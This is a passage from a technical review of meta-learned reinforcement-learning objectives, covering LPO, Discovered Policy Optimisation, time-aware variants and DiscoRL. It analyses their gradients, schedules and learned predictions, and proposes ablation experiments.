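Lu and colleagues trained the network with evolution strategies on a single task, the four-legged robot Ant in the physics simulator Brax. In each of 672 generations, they trained agents for 30 million steps under each of 32 perturbed versions of the penalty and scored them by their final return. These about 21,500 complete training runs took two days on four GPUs. More search time would still have raised the scores, so LPO comes from an unfinished search. Searches on other environments generally produced penalties with similar features, and shorter searches with different sets of inputs also worked well.

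### What the heat map shows

Lu and colleagues mapped the derivative of r·A − f(r, A) with respect to r, with the ratio r on the horizontal axis and the advantage A on the vertical axis. The update raises the probability of the action where the derivative is positive and lowers it where the derivative is negative. PPO's map is blank in the upper right and lower left, where clipping removes the gradient. The two features of LPO that they consider important lie in these regions.

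The lower left contains actions that have a negative advantage and that the policy already takes less often than before. PPO stops lowering their probability once r falls to 1 − ε. LPO's derivative is positive roughly everywhere below 1 − ε, so the update raises their probability again. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a term from an earlier hand-designed variant of PPO. Rollback keeps a poor-looking action near r = 1 − ε, where the agent still tries it occasionally.

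The upper right contains actions with a positive advantage that the policy already takes more often than before. PPO gives these actions no gradient once the probability ratio exceeds 1 + ε. LPO still makes them more likely, but its gradient gradually weakens and eventually vanishes for the most extreme advantages, which may be errors in the value estimates. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism.

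PPO treats these two cases symmetrically, but Lu and colleagues argue that they affect exploration differently. Making a promising action more likely may mean trying something new, while making a poor-looking action less likely always means exploring it less. Both features should therefore spread the policy's probability over more actions. On Ant, over ten seeds, the policy's entropy fell during training under every method but stayed significantly higher with LPO than with PPO. The penalty contains no explicit entropy bonus, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the search implicitly discovered entropy maximisation.

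Lu and colleagues left the spikes near r = 1, in the upper left and lower right, out of the formula as likely artifacts. The spikes appeared consistently in searches that started from PPO, and the architecture allows them. Inputs such as 1 − r change at a constant rate around r = 1, so the network's output can too. The last step removes this slope only until the output exceeds a millionth, so the penalty is flat at r = 1, as the theory requires, but can be steep a tiny distance away.

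A second search, LPO-Zero, did not start from PPO. It ran for two days on 350 accelerators, using five tasks according to the main text and four according to an appendix. The penalty it found performed much worse than LPO's. Its map has no consistent spikes, but it has something like PPO's clipping threshold for negative advantages only. The search thus arrived at a similar asymmetry from scratch, restraining falling probabilities more than rising ones. It found plain clipping rather than rollback, so it supports the analysis of the asymmetry better than the analysis of rollback.

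### The formula

Lu and colleagues then wrote a penalty by hand that has both features, and named the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation:

f = max( 0, (r − 1)A − α·tanh((r − 1)A/α) ) if A ≥ 0, with α = 2

f = max( 0, A·log r − β·tanh(A·log r/β) ) if A < 0, with β = 0.6

Both lines have the form x − α·tanh(x/α). For small x, tanh(x/α) is almost equal to x/α, so the two terms nearly cancel and the penalty is close to zero. For large x the tanh levels off and the penalty grows as fast as x does. The slope of the full objective, r·A − f, follows by differentiation:

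A·[1 − tanh²((r − 1)A/α)] for A > 0 and r > 1

A·[1 − tanh²(A·log r/β)/r] for A < 0 and r < 1

Everywhere else the penalty is zero and the slope is A, as it is with PPO. The paper gives no worked numbers, so the slopes in this table were calculated for this reference.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO with a band of 0.2 | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.94 |
| +1 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.79 |
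| +4 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.8 | −1, then 0 below this ratio | −0.84 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0 | +2.10 |

The first two rows show the optimism, since an action whose probability has doubled still gets 79% of the full push. The third row shows the caution, because an action with the same ratio but four times the advantage gets a much weaker push.

With A = −1, the push reverses near r = 0.56. The reversal comes from the logarithm, whose derivative, 1/r, grows as r shrinks. If the logarithm were replaced by r − 1, as in the first line of the formula, the push would shrink towards zero but never change sign. The turning point depends on the advantage: it is near 0.41 for A = −0.5 and near 0.70 for A = −2, and reaches 0.8 only at about A = −3.9. Since Lu and colleagues normalise the advantages in each batch, that is nearly four standard deviations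 below the average. With ε = 0.2, the formula's rollback therefore starts at a lower r for most actions than LPO's, which they describe as starting "roughly below 1 − ε".

The two-door example shows how the features interact. Normalising turns the advantages of +0.4 and −0.4 into +1 and −1. Suppose the agent keeps updating on one batch in which each door appears equally often, and the right door's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The ratios are then 1.5 for the right door and 0.5 for the left. PPO's gradient is zero at this point, because it disappears once the right door's probability passes 0.6. The formula still pushes the right door up with a slope of 0.94 and the left door up with a slope of 0.34. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the right door's probability keeps rising until the slopes balance, at about 0.79. The rollback on the left door stops the policy there,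 because the push on the right door never reaches zero by itself. The resulting policy is less random than PPO's, although Lu and colleagues associate the formula with more randomness.

### Comparisons with PPO

On Brax, Lu and colleagues trained agents with ten random seeds per task. The formula matched LPO, and both beat PPO on most tasks, with less variation between runs. PPO was a fair baseline because Lu and colleagues added advantage normalisation to it, which helped on most tasks, and ran the new methods with PPO's settings without retuning them. Those settings, such as the length of training, differ between tasks, so LPO had to work with settings that were not used on Ant.

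They also compared the three methods on MinAtar, the simplified Atari games, again with ten seeds. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for the other two methods, which if anything favours PPO. The paper presents the learning curves as a test far from the training task, but its text claims to beat PPO only on Brax.

Lu and colleagues warn that this kind of search could overfit to details of the code it runs in. LPO was learned in Brax's implementation of PPO, which makes many choices that save computing time but require more samples. The formula could have the same weakness, because they modelled it on LPO.

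### Whether the two features explain the results

The formula's match with LPO is grade 3 evidence. It shows that a penalty with rollback and cautious optimism is enough to reach LPO's scores on these tasks, without the rest of the network's detail. It does not show that both features are necessary, because Lu and colleagues did not publish results for a formula with only one of them. Replacing log r with r − 1 in the second line would be an easy test, since it would remove the rollback but keep a gradual brake.

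The evidence about entropy is weaker still. On Ant, LPO's agents had higher entropy and higher returns than PPO's, but the higher entropy need not have caused the higher returns. One could test this by adding an entropy bonus to PPO until its policies were as random as LPO's. If entropy fully explained the gap in returns, this change would close it. Lu and colleagues did not report this experiment, though it would be a natural one because PPO often runs without an entropy bonus on Brax. Goldie and colleagues, for example, set the bonus to zero on Brax and to 0.01 on MinAtar.

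Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) have since tested the link between clipping and entropy directly in language models, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is the language model, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In one experiment, they gave a model a first update and made four identical copies. For the second update, one copy had no clipping, one had clipping only for negative advantages, one only for positive advantages, and one for both. Clipping for negative advantages raised the entropy, and clipping for positive advantages lowered it by more than twice as much. Each effect had the same direction whether or not the other kind of clipping was on.

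This result suggests a plausible mechanism for the entropy finding. LPO restrains decreases in probability more than PPO does and restrains increases less, and by this account both differences should raise entropy. But Park and colleagues derive the effect for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a single action. In the model they examined, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of states at the start of training and in 92% later on. When they started from a model with random weights, whose policy is close to uniform, clipping had no such effect. The two-door policy also starts out uniform, which helps explain why the formula makes it less random than PPO does. Nobody has checked whether the Brax agents, which use continuous motor commands, are closer to the concentrated case or the uniform one.

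Park and colleagues also tested whether higher entropy helps. They turned off clipping for positive advantages in a 7-billion-parameter model and gave it 32 attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, but the average score per attempt hardly changed, at 38.2% against 38.0%. Across 15 clipping settings in a smaller model, higher entropy again went with a higher share of problems solved at least once and had no clear relation to the average score. The kind of change that LPO makes can therefore raise entropy without raising the average score, which is the closer of the two measures to the average return used on Brax. Higher entropy could still matter more on Brax, where an agent that stops exploring too early may never find a good way of walking.

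### Later searches for drift functions

Later work has retrained LPO, but no study seems to have repeated the original ten-seed comparison of PPO, LPO and the formula. Jackson and colleagues trained LPO on the MinAtar game Space Invaders and tested it with three seeds, mainly as a baseline for a version that also receives the remaining training time. Early in training, that version shows the same rollback and optimism as the original LPO, and by the end it shows the reverse. One setting was 8.0 for LPO and 0.5 for PPO, so the two were not tested under identical conditions.

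To compare ways of finding a drift function, Goldie and colleagues ran new searches on Ant and on four MinAtar games, one search for each, and tested the results with 16 seeds. Copying LPO into another network, or into a formula found by an automatic search, gave similar returns. The automatic formulas are hard to read, and at least one looks theoretically unsound. As printed, the formula from MinAtar gives a penalty of about −0.055 at r = 0.9 and A = 1, and its slope at r = 1 is not zero. The negative penalty and the nonzero slope both break the conditions for a drift function, unless the surrounding code corrects them. The formula that Lu and colleagues found by eye is shorter and provably valid.

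The most informative comparison involves drift functions written by a language model. Goldie and colleagues gave o3-mini PPO's penalty as a starting point and asked for better ones. On Ant, its best proposal was

|A|·(|log r| − ε)²

applied only where PPO would clip, but with the band measured in log r. Differentiating the resulting objective, with ε = 0.2, gives a slope of +0.73 at A = 1 and r = 1.5. At A = −1 and r = 0.5 the slope is +0.97, and the push reverses near r = 0.6. This penalty has both of LPO's features, although the language model never saw LPO's map. Goldie and colleagues noticed that the language model's functions often resembled the learned ones when they plotted the gradients. The agreement is not fully independent, because the prompt encouraged the model to draw on the literature, which by then included LPO.

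The proposal from MinAtar does the opposite of LPO. For negative advantages, where LPO has rollback, it applies no penalty, because its code multiplies a positive factor by A and replaces negative results with zero. For positive advantages, where LPO is optimistic, it penalises change heavily enough to cause rollback, and the push reverses at about r = 1.19. At A = 1 and r = 1.5, the slope is about −3.5.

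Even so, Goldie and colleagues found that the language model's functions transferred better to new environments than LPO and its copies, but did worse in the environments used for the search. If that holds for the MinAtar function on its own, LPO's two features are not necessary for a drift function to transfer well. The evidence is limited because each function came from a single search, and the language model's functions, unlike LPO, could use PPO's clipping setting. But the result counts against treating rollback and cautious optimism as general principles of good policy updates.

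### The same shapes in hand-designed rules

One of the two features had already appeared in a rule designed by people. A few months before LPO, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *The Sufficiency of Off-Policyness and Soft Clipping*, replaced PPO's clipping with an S-shaped function of r. The slope of their objective is

A·[1 − tanh²(τ(r − 1)/2)]

where τ sets how quickly the push fades. This has the same shape as the formula's slope for positive advantages, and the two are identical when A = τ. The difference is that the formula's push fades sooner for larger advantages. Chen and colleagues found better policies far outside the region that PPO's clipping allows, which supports the optimistic half of LPO. Their function treats negative advantages in the same way, so the push on a poor action fades but never reverses.

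*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same slope to train large language models, with two values of τ that make the push fade faster for negative advantages. The researchers chose this because language models have large vocabularies, so lowering the probability of one token raises the probabilities of many others, most of them irrelevant. This can make training unstable. They tested the choice by varying the two values and found that faster fading for negative advantages made an early collapse of training much less likely. Gao and colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models and used the method to train the Qwen3-VL series. They arrived at LPO's asymmetry by a different argument, but their rule has no rollback either.

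A smoother boundary does not always help. *OR Else* (2026) replaces clipping in language-model training with a smooth objective based on log r, and compares the two with three seeds each. In ordinary PPO, the smooth objective raised the average reward-model score from 0.195 to 0.500. In a variant that estimates advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt, it scored slightly lower than clipping, and the policy still drifted far from its starting point. The effect of the penalty's shape depended on how training estimated advantages, which is among the things Mirror Learning's guarantee assumes.

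## Rules that are told how much training is left

LPO's penalty is the same function of r and A throughout training, but hand-designed methods often change as training goes on. Many lower the step size, for example, and Jackson and colleagues cite a version of PPO whose clipping band shrinks. In their 2024 paper, they gave LPG and LPO the training time as an extra input and searched again to see whether this would produce a schedule.

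A fixed rule's effects can change during training because its inputs change. As an agent trained with LPG becomes more certain, the action probabilities that LPG receives rise. But those inputs do not distinguish a run of 1 million steps from the first million steps of a run of 10 million. Suppose the rewards in the two-door example are noisy, and the left door looks better after a few trips. The agent should keep trying the right door if it has a thousand updates left, but take the left door if it has only one. A rule that receives the same r and A in both cases has to make the same update.

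### The time inputs

Let n be the number of steps the agent has taken and N the total number it will take. TA-LPG, the time-aware version of LPG, receives LPG's usual inputs plus n/N and log N at every step. TA-LPO, the time-aware version of LPO, receives LPO's eight inputs and a second copy of them multiplied by n/N. It does not receive N, because its search used only one training length.

Because of the multiplication, all 16 inputs are zero at r = 1, so the penalty remains a valid drift function throughout training and the theory still applies. If n/N were an input on its own, it would not be zero at r = 1, and the network could then penalise an agent for keeping its old policy.

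The multiplication also restricts the schedules that the search can find. If x stands for the eight original inputs, the first layer of the network computes

W₁x + (n/N)·W₂x = (W₁ + (n/N)·W₂)x

At any point in training, TA-LPO is therefore an ordinary LPO network. Its first-layer weights move in a straight line from W₁ to W₁ + W₂ over the run. Because the network is nonlinear, the penalty can change less evenly than the weights.

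Jackson and colleagues searched for TA-LPO on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders, with runs of 10 million steps. For TA-LPG they used random grid worlds with varying training lengths, and replaced the original LPG's meta-gradients with evolution strategies. Because a poor rule can score well on an easy world, they tested each mirrored pair of rules on the same world and recorded only which one did better.

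### From optimism to pessimism

Jackson and colleagues plotted TA-LPO as three heat maps like those used for LPO, one each for the start, middle and end of training. The first map has LPO's two main features, and in the last map the two features have swapped places.

| Action | PPO | TA-LPO at the start | TA-LPO at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage, already much more likely than before | No push | Push continues upwards | Push reverses, downwards |
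| Negative advantage, already much less likely than before | No push | Push reverses, upwards | Push continues downwards |

Jackson and colleagues call the early objective optimistic and the late one pessimistic and highly risk-averse. They also observe that the average slope is positive across the first map and negative across the last. They take this to mean that the rule first maximises entropy and later minimises it, because a positive slope raises the probability of every sampled action.

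That last argument is weak. In the two-door example, pushing both doors up equally changes nothing, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. In general, the average of r over the old policy's actions is always 1, so adding c·r to the objective adds only the constant c. Entropy depends on how the push differs between actions, which the average over a map does not show. Measuring TA-LPO's entropy directly would settle the question, but the published entropy curves are for TA-LPG.

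TA-LPG has too many inputs for a heat map, so Jackson and colleagues measured the agents it trained. With LPG, the policy's entropy fell during training along the same curve whatever the training length. With TA-LPG, it fell more slowly in longer runs and, except in very short ones, reached a similar minimum by the end. The updates were also smaller in longer runs. These curves show that the rule responds to the training length, but not how it does so.

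### Performance and unseen training lengths

Jackson and colleagues compared TA-LPG with LPG on grid worlds and mazes that the search had not used. They ran the search with five seeds and tested the resulting rules with 128 seeds. Both rules came from evolution strategies, so the time inputs were the main difference between them. TA-LPG had a higher final return at every training length. On a task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps that LPG needed, and on one with dense rewards, it kept improving after LPG had levelled off.

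TA-LPG's agents in longer runs were usually behind those in shorter runs at the same step and overtook them only later, as one would expect if the rule gives up early reward for exploration. Jackson and colleagues also found that giving LPG a tuned step-size schedule made no significant difference, which counts against the simpler explanation that LPG only lacked a good schedule.

They tested TA-LPO on MinAtar and on the simulated robots of Brax, with three seeds per task. It beat LPO and PPO on a wide range of these tasks, though it often passed PPO only towards the end of training. The Brax runs lasted 50 million steps, five times as long as the runs used in the search. This is a mild test of how well the rule handles an unseen training length, because n/N goes from 0 to 1 however long the run is.

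Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, which introduced OPEN, a learned optimiser that turns the gradients of PPO's objective into parameter changes. One of its inputs is the proportion of training completed. They meta-trained one version on grid worlds with runs of exactly 30 million steps, then tried other lengths with 64 seeds each. OPEN beat Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, at every length in all the environments except a grid world and a maze, where it did not beat Adam at the shortest length. Short runs are harder for such a rule because an agent that is still exploring when training stops gets no benefit from that exploration.

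### What the search contributed to the schedule

Jackson and colleagues also trained TA-LPG with meta-gradients, the method Oh and colleagues had used for LPG. The network and its time inputs were the same, but agents trained with the resulting rule did worse at every training length, and their learning curves for different lengths were indistinguishable. The size of the updates changed with n/N, but in much the same way in long and short runs.

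Jackson and colleagues attribute the difference to the truncation bias described earlier, which evolution strategies avoid. The comparison fits this explanation, but the two search methods also differ in other ways, such as how stable they are when the rule is still poor.

The existence of a learned schedule is not evidence that it helps. The meta-gradient version of TA-LPG acquired one even though its search never credited an early update with its effect on the final return. TA-LPO's late pessimism looks sensible, because its search scored only the final policy and exploring just before the end brings no benefit. One could test TA-LPO's schedule without repeating the search by holding n/N at 0 for a whole run. If the late pessimism matters, the final return should fall. Jackson and colleagues did not report this experiment.

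The conclusion that meta-gradient methods cannot learn temporal awareness is too broad. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses gradients to tune the learning rate at each step of training an image classifier. Starting from a constant learning rate, it found a schedule that matched the best one from a grid search over standard schedules. The obstacle for TA-LPG was probably the short window rather than the use of gradients, though training on a fixed set of images is also much more stable than reinforcement learning.

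Lengthening the window creates other problems. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) found that meta-gradients became noisy, and meta-training sometimes collapsed, when the search often resumed from earlier runs while the learned optimiser was still unreliable. It addressed this by having a trusted optimiser guide the early stages, then gradually withdrawing that guidance.

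### The cost to readability

TA-LPO's penalty depends on n/N as well as on r and A, so a map of the penalty over r and A shows only one moment of training. The three published maps are samples from a continuous family. If the search had also varied the training length and supplied log N, each length would have needed its own series of maps, and showing three moments at each of three lengths would have taken nine maps.

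Jackson and colleagues did not extract a closed form from TA-LPO, so they had none to test against the network. The formula for Discovered Policy Optimisation is not enough, because it describes only the early behaviour. One could write a second penalty for the end of training and gradually shift weight from that formula to the new penalty as n/N grows. Any weighted average of two valid drift functions is also valid, so this blend would be valid under the theory. If agents trained with it matched those trained with TA-LPO, the explanation would reach grade 3. It is now at grade 1, because it only describes the rule's shape at three moments.

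Besides the gradient and the training proportion, OPEN receives running averages of the gradient over six timescales, the position of each weight in the agent's network and a measure of how inactive the neighbouring neuron is. Goldie and colleagues say that with so many components it is difficult to make strong claims about its behaviour. They did show that the training proportion is useful. They searched for 17 optimisers without it, and these trained worse agents on a shortened version of the game Breakout. Like the ablations of LPG, this comparison shows which inputs help the search, but not how the finished rule uses them.

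Whether OPEN reduces its step size during training depends on whether the step is measured in absolute terms or relative to the agent's weights. The absolute size of its updates stayed roughly constant, but the weights grew, so each update changed them by a smaller and smaller fraction. In relative terms, then, OPEN does reduce its step size, as people do when they set schedules by hand. Jackson and colleagues plotted the absolute size of TA-LPG's updates, which grew during training. Without the size of the weights, one cannot tell whether the relative changes grew too.

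Automatic methods have not produced a readable substitute for OPEN. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues tried to distil a version without memory into a formula, but the search settled on simple, almost constant functions. They also gave a language model a description of each input and asked it for alternatives, but it could not use the extra inputs correctly. For the version with memory, its best proposal was very close to Adam and used the extra inputs only to vary the learning rate between layers. TA-LPO should be an easier target, since its 16 inputs are all built from r, A and n/N.

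### Schedules written as code

Searches over programs avoid part of this problem, because a schedule written as code is visible. In the search by Li and colleagues, described earlier, many of the winning programs depend on training progress. The clearest example is in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. Several winning programs replace the lower estimate with a blend of the lower estimate and the average of the two, and change the blend during training. If the two estimates are 10 and 6, for instance, the blend can lie anywhere between 6 and 8.

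The direction of the change depends on the task. Programs for walking robots start near the average and move towards the lower estimate, so they go from optimism to pessimism, as TA-LPO does. Programs for robot arms and for driving instead become less pessimistic as training settles. TA-LPO's optimism concerns policy changes rather than value estimates, so these results do not directly contradict Jackson and colleagues. But they are a reason to be cautious about treating "optimistic first, pessimistic later" as a general principle, particularly because TA-LPO's schedule came from one game.

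Li and colleagues also recommend expressing time as the fraction of training completed, based on comparing a program that does this with one that switches behaviour at fixed step counts. When they moved four winning SAC programs to eight new walking tasks, the step-count program improved on the baseline in only two, while each of the other three improved on it in six or seven.

The advice makes sense for runs of different lengths, but the evidence for it is weak because the programs differ in more than their schedules. And if the new tasks used the same standard length of 1 million steps, a fixed step count would fall at the same fraction of every run. The fourth program's thresholds might then have failed because agents learn some tasks faster than others, and expressing the thresholds as fractions of training time would not correct for that.

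Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, use a single weight to shift an objective from imitation towards comparison as training advances. This is easy to interpret, but they chose the three schedules they tried by hand instead of discovering them.

Another option is to look for one objective that works throughout training. *AutoPref* (2026), which searches for objectives that train neural networks on combinatorial problems, scores each candidate on both an untrained policy and a partly trained one. Scoring only from the untrained policy would favour objectives that merely speed up early learning. A short evaluation can therefore select a rule that is implicitly suited to one stage of training, even if the rule has no time input.

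## DiscoRL: predictions with no assigned meaning at large scale

Oh and colleagues used only toy environments to find LPG. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same people applied the idea to full-size games with far more computation. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks. As with LPG, its agents make predictions that nobody has given a meaning, but these consist of 600 numbers instead of 30.

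### A loss with learned targets

In most reinforcement learning, a researcher writes down a loss function, which measures how far the agent's outputs are from where they should be, and the agent changes its parameters to reduce it. In DiscoRL a meta-network supplies the targets inside the loss. It takes in a stretch of experience, including the rewards and the agent's own predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. In outline, the agent reduces

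mismatch(π, π̂) + mismatch(y, ŷ)

where π is the policy, y stands for the predictions, and π̂ and ŷ are the meta-network's targets.

DiscoRL's policy target gives a probability for every action, while LPG outputs a single number for the action taken. In the two-door example, the target for the room might be 0.6 for the right door and 0.4 for the left.

The targets for y determine what y comes to represent. If the meta-network always set the target for one prediction to the reward plus the discounted next prediction, that prediction would become an ordinary value function. If the target used the policy's current entropy instead of the reward, the prediction would estimate the policy's future entropy. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are arbitrary at first. Meta-gradients from many agents then improve it, but this process doesn't reward predictions for having any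 particular meaning.

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the released version of the rule, which has 754,778 parameters, nearly four times as many as LPG. It contains two recurrent networks, one of which processes each batch of experience, as LPG's LSTM does. The other has no counterpart in LPG and uses 128 units to carry a memory from one update to the next over the agent's whole lifetime.

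Unlike LPG, DiscoRL also has its agents predict ordinary action values. The targets for these values come from Retrace, a human-designed calculation related to temporal-difference learning. The discovered predictions therefore don't have to serve as a value function, and the search could use them for whatever a value function leaves out.

### Disco57 and Disco103

The two versions of the rule differ in the environments used to find them. Oh and colleagues found Disco57 using the 57 Atari games, then tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For Disco103, they added the 16 ProcGen and 30 DMLab-30 environments to the search, so only the tests on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules. They report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments used for discovery.

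The searches for these rules took a lot of compute. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the search for Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 Google TPU cores.

The code for discovering and testing rules is public, but the only public weights are Disco103's. Luo notes that the original team used Disco57 to analyze bootstrapping and what the predictions mean. As with LPG and GROOVE, different training environments can produce different rules, so a finding about Disco57 may not hold for Disco103. Other researchers can look for the same patterns in Disco103, but they would have to run a new search to check the original finding on a Disco57 of their own.

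### What the predictions seem to encode

Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions identify important features of upcoming events over moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and the policy's future entropy.

The entropy finding goes beyond the regressions on LPG's vectors, which showed only information about future rewards. Future policy entropy describes the agent's own behaviour, and an update rule could use it, for example, to give less weight to outcomes that follow a stretch of nearly random actions. If the meta-network does something like that, the search has found a use for a quantity that standard update rules do not predict.

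But a prediction can carry information about entropy without being a forecast of it. In the two-door example, the second room has only one action, so the policy's entropy there is zero, and the agent is about to receive a reward of 2. In the first room, an undecided agent has an entropy of 0.69 and no certain reward. A decoder could work out both the coming entropy and the coming reward from a prediction that only identified the room. In a real game, the shared layers of the agent's network contain much information about the state, and some of it will reach y regardless of how the rule uses y.

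One control would be to run the same decoder on the agent's value estimates and current policy. If it did as well, y would add nothing to them. A second would be to decode the predictions of agents trained with an untrained meta-network. Anything still decodable would come from the agent's network, not the discovered rule.

One would have to change the information to show that the rule uses it. One could take a batch of real experience and shift y so that the decoder's estimate of future entropy rises, leaving the rewards and actions unchanged. If the meta-network relies on such a forecast, π̂ should change in a consistent direction, and much less after an equally large shift in a direction unrelated to entropy. One could then apply the shift throughout an agent's training and see whether the agent learns worse in the way the account predicts.

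The hardest test would replace y with human-designed forecasts of entropy and large rewards, converted to the form that the meta-network takes as input. If agents still learned equally well, the two named features would be sufficient. *Augmenting Supervised Learning by Meta-learning Unsupervised Local Rules* (2021) shows why such a test is useful. The paper analysed a learned rule for changing the weights of a supervised network and found that a linear function of one input explained almost all the variance in the rule's outputs. Applying that function directly, as a weight change of about 2·v, made the network worse, although the learned rule had improved it. One suggested reason was that the rule was analysed after learning had finished, when it might no longer have been doing anything useful. Another was that the linear fit described the average of several learned rules, which may not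 be a good rule even if each of them is.

All of these experiments are possible because Disco103's weights are open, so anyone can run the meta-network on altered inputs. Three studies from 2026 used the weights to intervene on the rule's memory, switch the predictions off, and run the rule in settings that its search had not covered. None of them decoded the discovered predictions or edited particular features of them.

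### The memory that lasts a lifetime

The time-aware rules in the previous section received training progress as an input. Disco103 can behave differently early and late in training without that input, because its second recurrent network can accumulate a record of what has happened in its memory. Luo tested what this record contributes. The rule's weights stayed fixed and the agents learned normally, but after each update Luo could set the memory to zero, return it to an earlier state, or overwrite it with the memory from another run.

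Most of the tests used Catch, the falling-pellet game, with 12 seeds per condition. Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000, which leaves the best policy unchanged but alters every number the rule receives. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, Disco103 scored above 0.8 at all seven multipliers tested. With the memory held at zero, it scored above 0.8 only at multipliers of 1 or more. At a multiplier of 0.01, it scored 0.98 with the memory and 0.01 without it.

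The memory was necessary for small rewards but not sufficient. Disco103 also uses human-designed running averages to normalise the size of its advantages and temporal-difference errors. When Luo froze these averages after the first update and left the memory alone, the score at a reward scale of 0.01 again fell to 0.01. At a scale of 0.1, freezing the averages did no harm but zeroing the memory lowered the score to 0.18, so the two components have partly different functions. The dependence on the memory was the same with three different encodings of the value function, which rules out the encoding as the cause.

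The effect also varied between games. On the MinAtar version of Breakout, Disco103 worked with every reward multiplier from 0.01 to 100, with or without its memory. On Freeway, another MinAtar game, it hardly learned without the memory, even with ordinary rewards.

Luo tested the effect of stopping the memory early on a larger version of Catch with 20,000 updates. The normal rule finished at 0.97, compared with 0.95 when the memory stopped changing after update 400 and 0.79 when it was held at zero throughout. Most of the memory's benefit in this task therefore came from something it had acquired in the first 2% of training. It seems to act more like a stored setting than a clock, since stopping a clock that early should have lowered the score much more.

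The transplants support this reading. Luo took memories from agents that had trained for 400 updates and gave them to new agents whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001. Some of the donors had trained with the same multiplier and others with a multiplier of 1,000. In half of the runs the memory could then change as usual, and in the other half Luo restored the transplanted memory after every update.

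| Memory given to the new agent | Free to change | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| From a donor with the same multiplier | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| From a donor with a multiplier of 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.44 |

New agents with an ordinary memory scored 0.68. A memory from a suitable donor worked even when it never changed, but one from an unsuitable donor severely hurt performance unless the rule could update it. For new agents with large rewards, every condition scored about 0.99, so the source of the memory made almost no difference.

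Random memories held fixed scored 0.44, while a memory held at zero in the first experiment scored 0.004 with the same small rewards. Neither contains any history, so missing history cannot fully explain why zeroing does so much harm. Zero may simply be a bad setting for small rewards. The comparison is rough because the two experiments ran on different hardware, and the normal rule itself scored 0.83 in one and 0.68 in the other at this multiplier. Still, it is a reason to treat the gap between the normal and zeroed rules as an upper estimate of how much accumulated history contributes to the score.

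Luo also analyzed the contents of the memory. At the end of training on Catch, differences in the reward multiplier accounted for about 99% of the variance between the memories of different runs, and two directions captured nearly all of it. This is a much stronger association than most decoding results. Luo then tested whether particular directions in the memory affect learning, but none of the eight contrasts showed a clear effect with 12 test seeds per comparison. The interventions on the whole memory show that it matters and under what conditions, which is grade 4 evidence about the component. They don't show which part of its contents the rule uses, or how.

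### Switching the predictions off

In the most direct test of the discovered predictions, Luo set their losses to zero, so the agents no longer trained them. The agents still had their ordinary value function and the meta-network's policy targets. On an 8×8 Catch grid, the final score barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.997. On a 16×16 grid, it fell from 0.99 to 0.22.

On an easy task like the small grid, an agent can learn from Disco103 without the discovered predictions. Training them even made agents recover slightly more slowly when Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through. After the change, the average score was 0.62 without the predictions and 0.56 with them. When the rewarded outcome changed instead, the averages were 0.65 without them and 0.52 with them.

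The collapse on the large grid has several possible explanations. The pellet takes about twice as long to fall, so the reward comes later, and forecasts of distant events might be more useful. The prediction losses also train the layers that the policy shares with the predictions. Predicting almost anything about the future can help a network form useful features, and a larger grid makes features harder to learn. The meta-network also still receives the predictions as inputs. With the prediction losses off, these inputs come from untrained outputs, and this alone may make the policy targets poor.

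Two experiments would separate these explanations. One would keep the losses but give the meta-network predictions from unrelated states, so that the shared layers still benefit while the meta-network loses the information. The other would let the losses train only the final layer that produces the predictions, which would remove the benefit to the shared layers but still give the meta-network the information. Both are possible with the released weights.

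Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, switched off the same kind of loss in agents that learn alongside a partner. Without it, the policy's entropy fell by 0.228 more and its gradients grew larger. Luo and Li conclude that the predictions act as a regulariser that keeps the policy from settling too early. The result is consistent with the finding that the predictions carry information about policy entropy, but doesn't confirm it, because an extra loss on shared layers could slow a policy's collapse whatever the predictions were about.

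Luo and Li's other claim about the predictions is that the 600-category prediction had lost most of its detail because the partner kept changing. They infer this from its entropy, which they report as 8.485 nats, almost exactly the theoretical maximum. But the entropy of a distribution over 600 categories cannot exceed ln 600, or about 6.40 nats. A maximum of 8.485 would need more than 4,800 categories. The figure either measures something else or contains an error, and until someone establishes which, it is not evidence that the predictions were uninformative. Luo and Li also describe these outputs as forecasts of future values or observations, although the rule's designers assigned them no such meaning.

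One of Luo's exploration tests is also relevant to entropy. In DeepSea, an agent finds the reward only after a long sequence of correct moves. At a depth of 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, but in only 4 when a bonus for policy entropy was added. The version with the bonus also used a different learning rate, so we can't attribute the drop to the bonus alone, but the result is consistent with the rule already regulating entropy and the bonus interfering.

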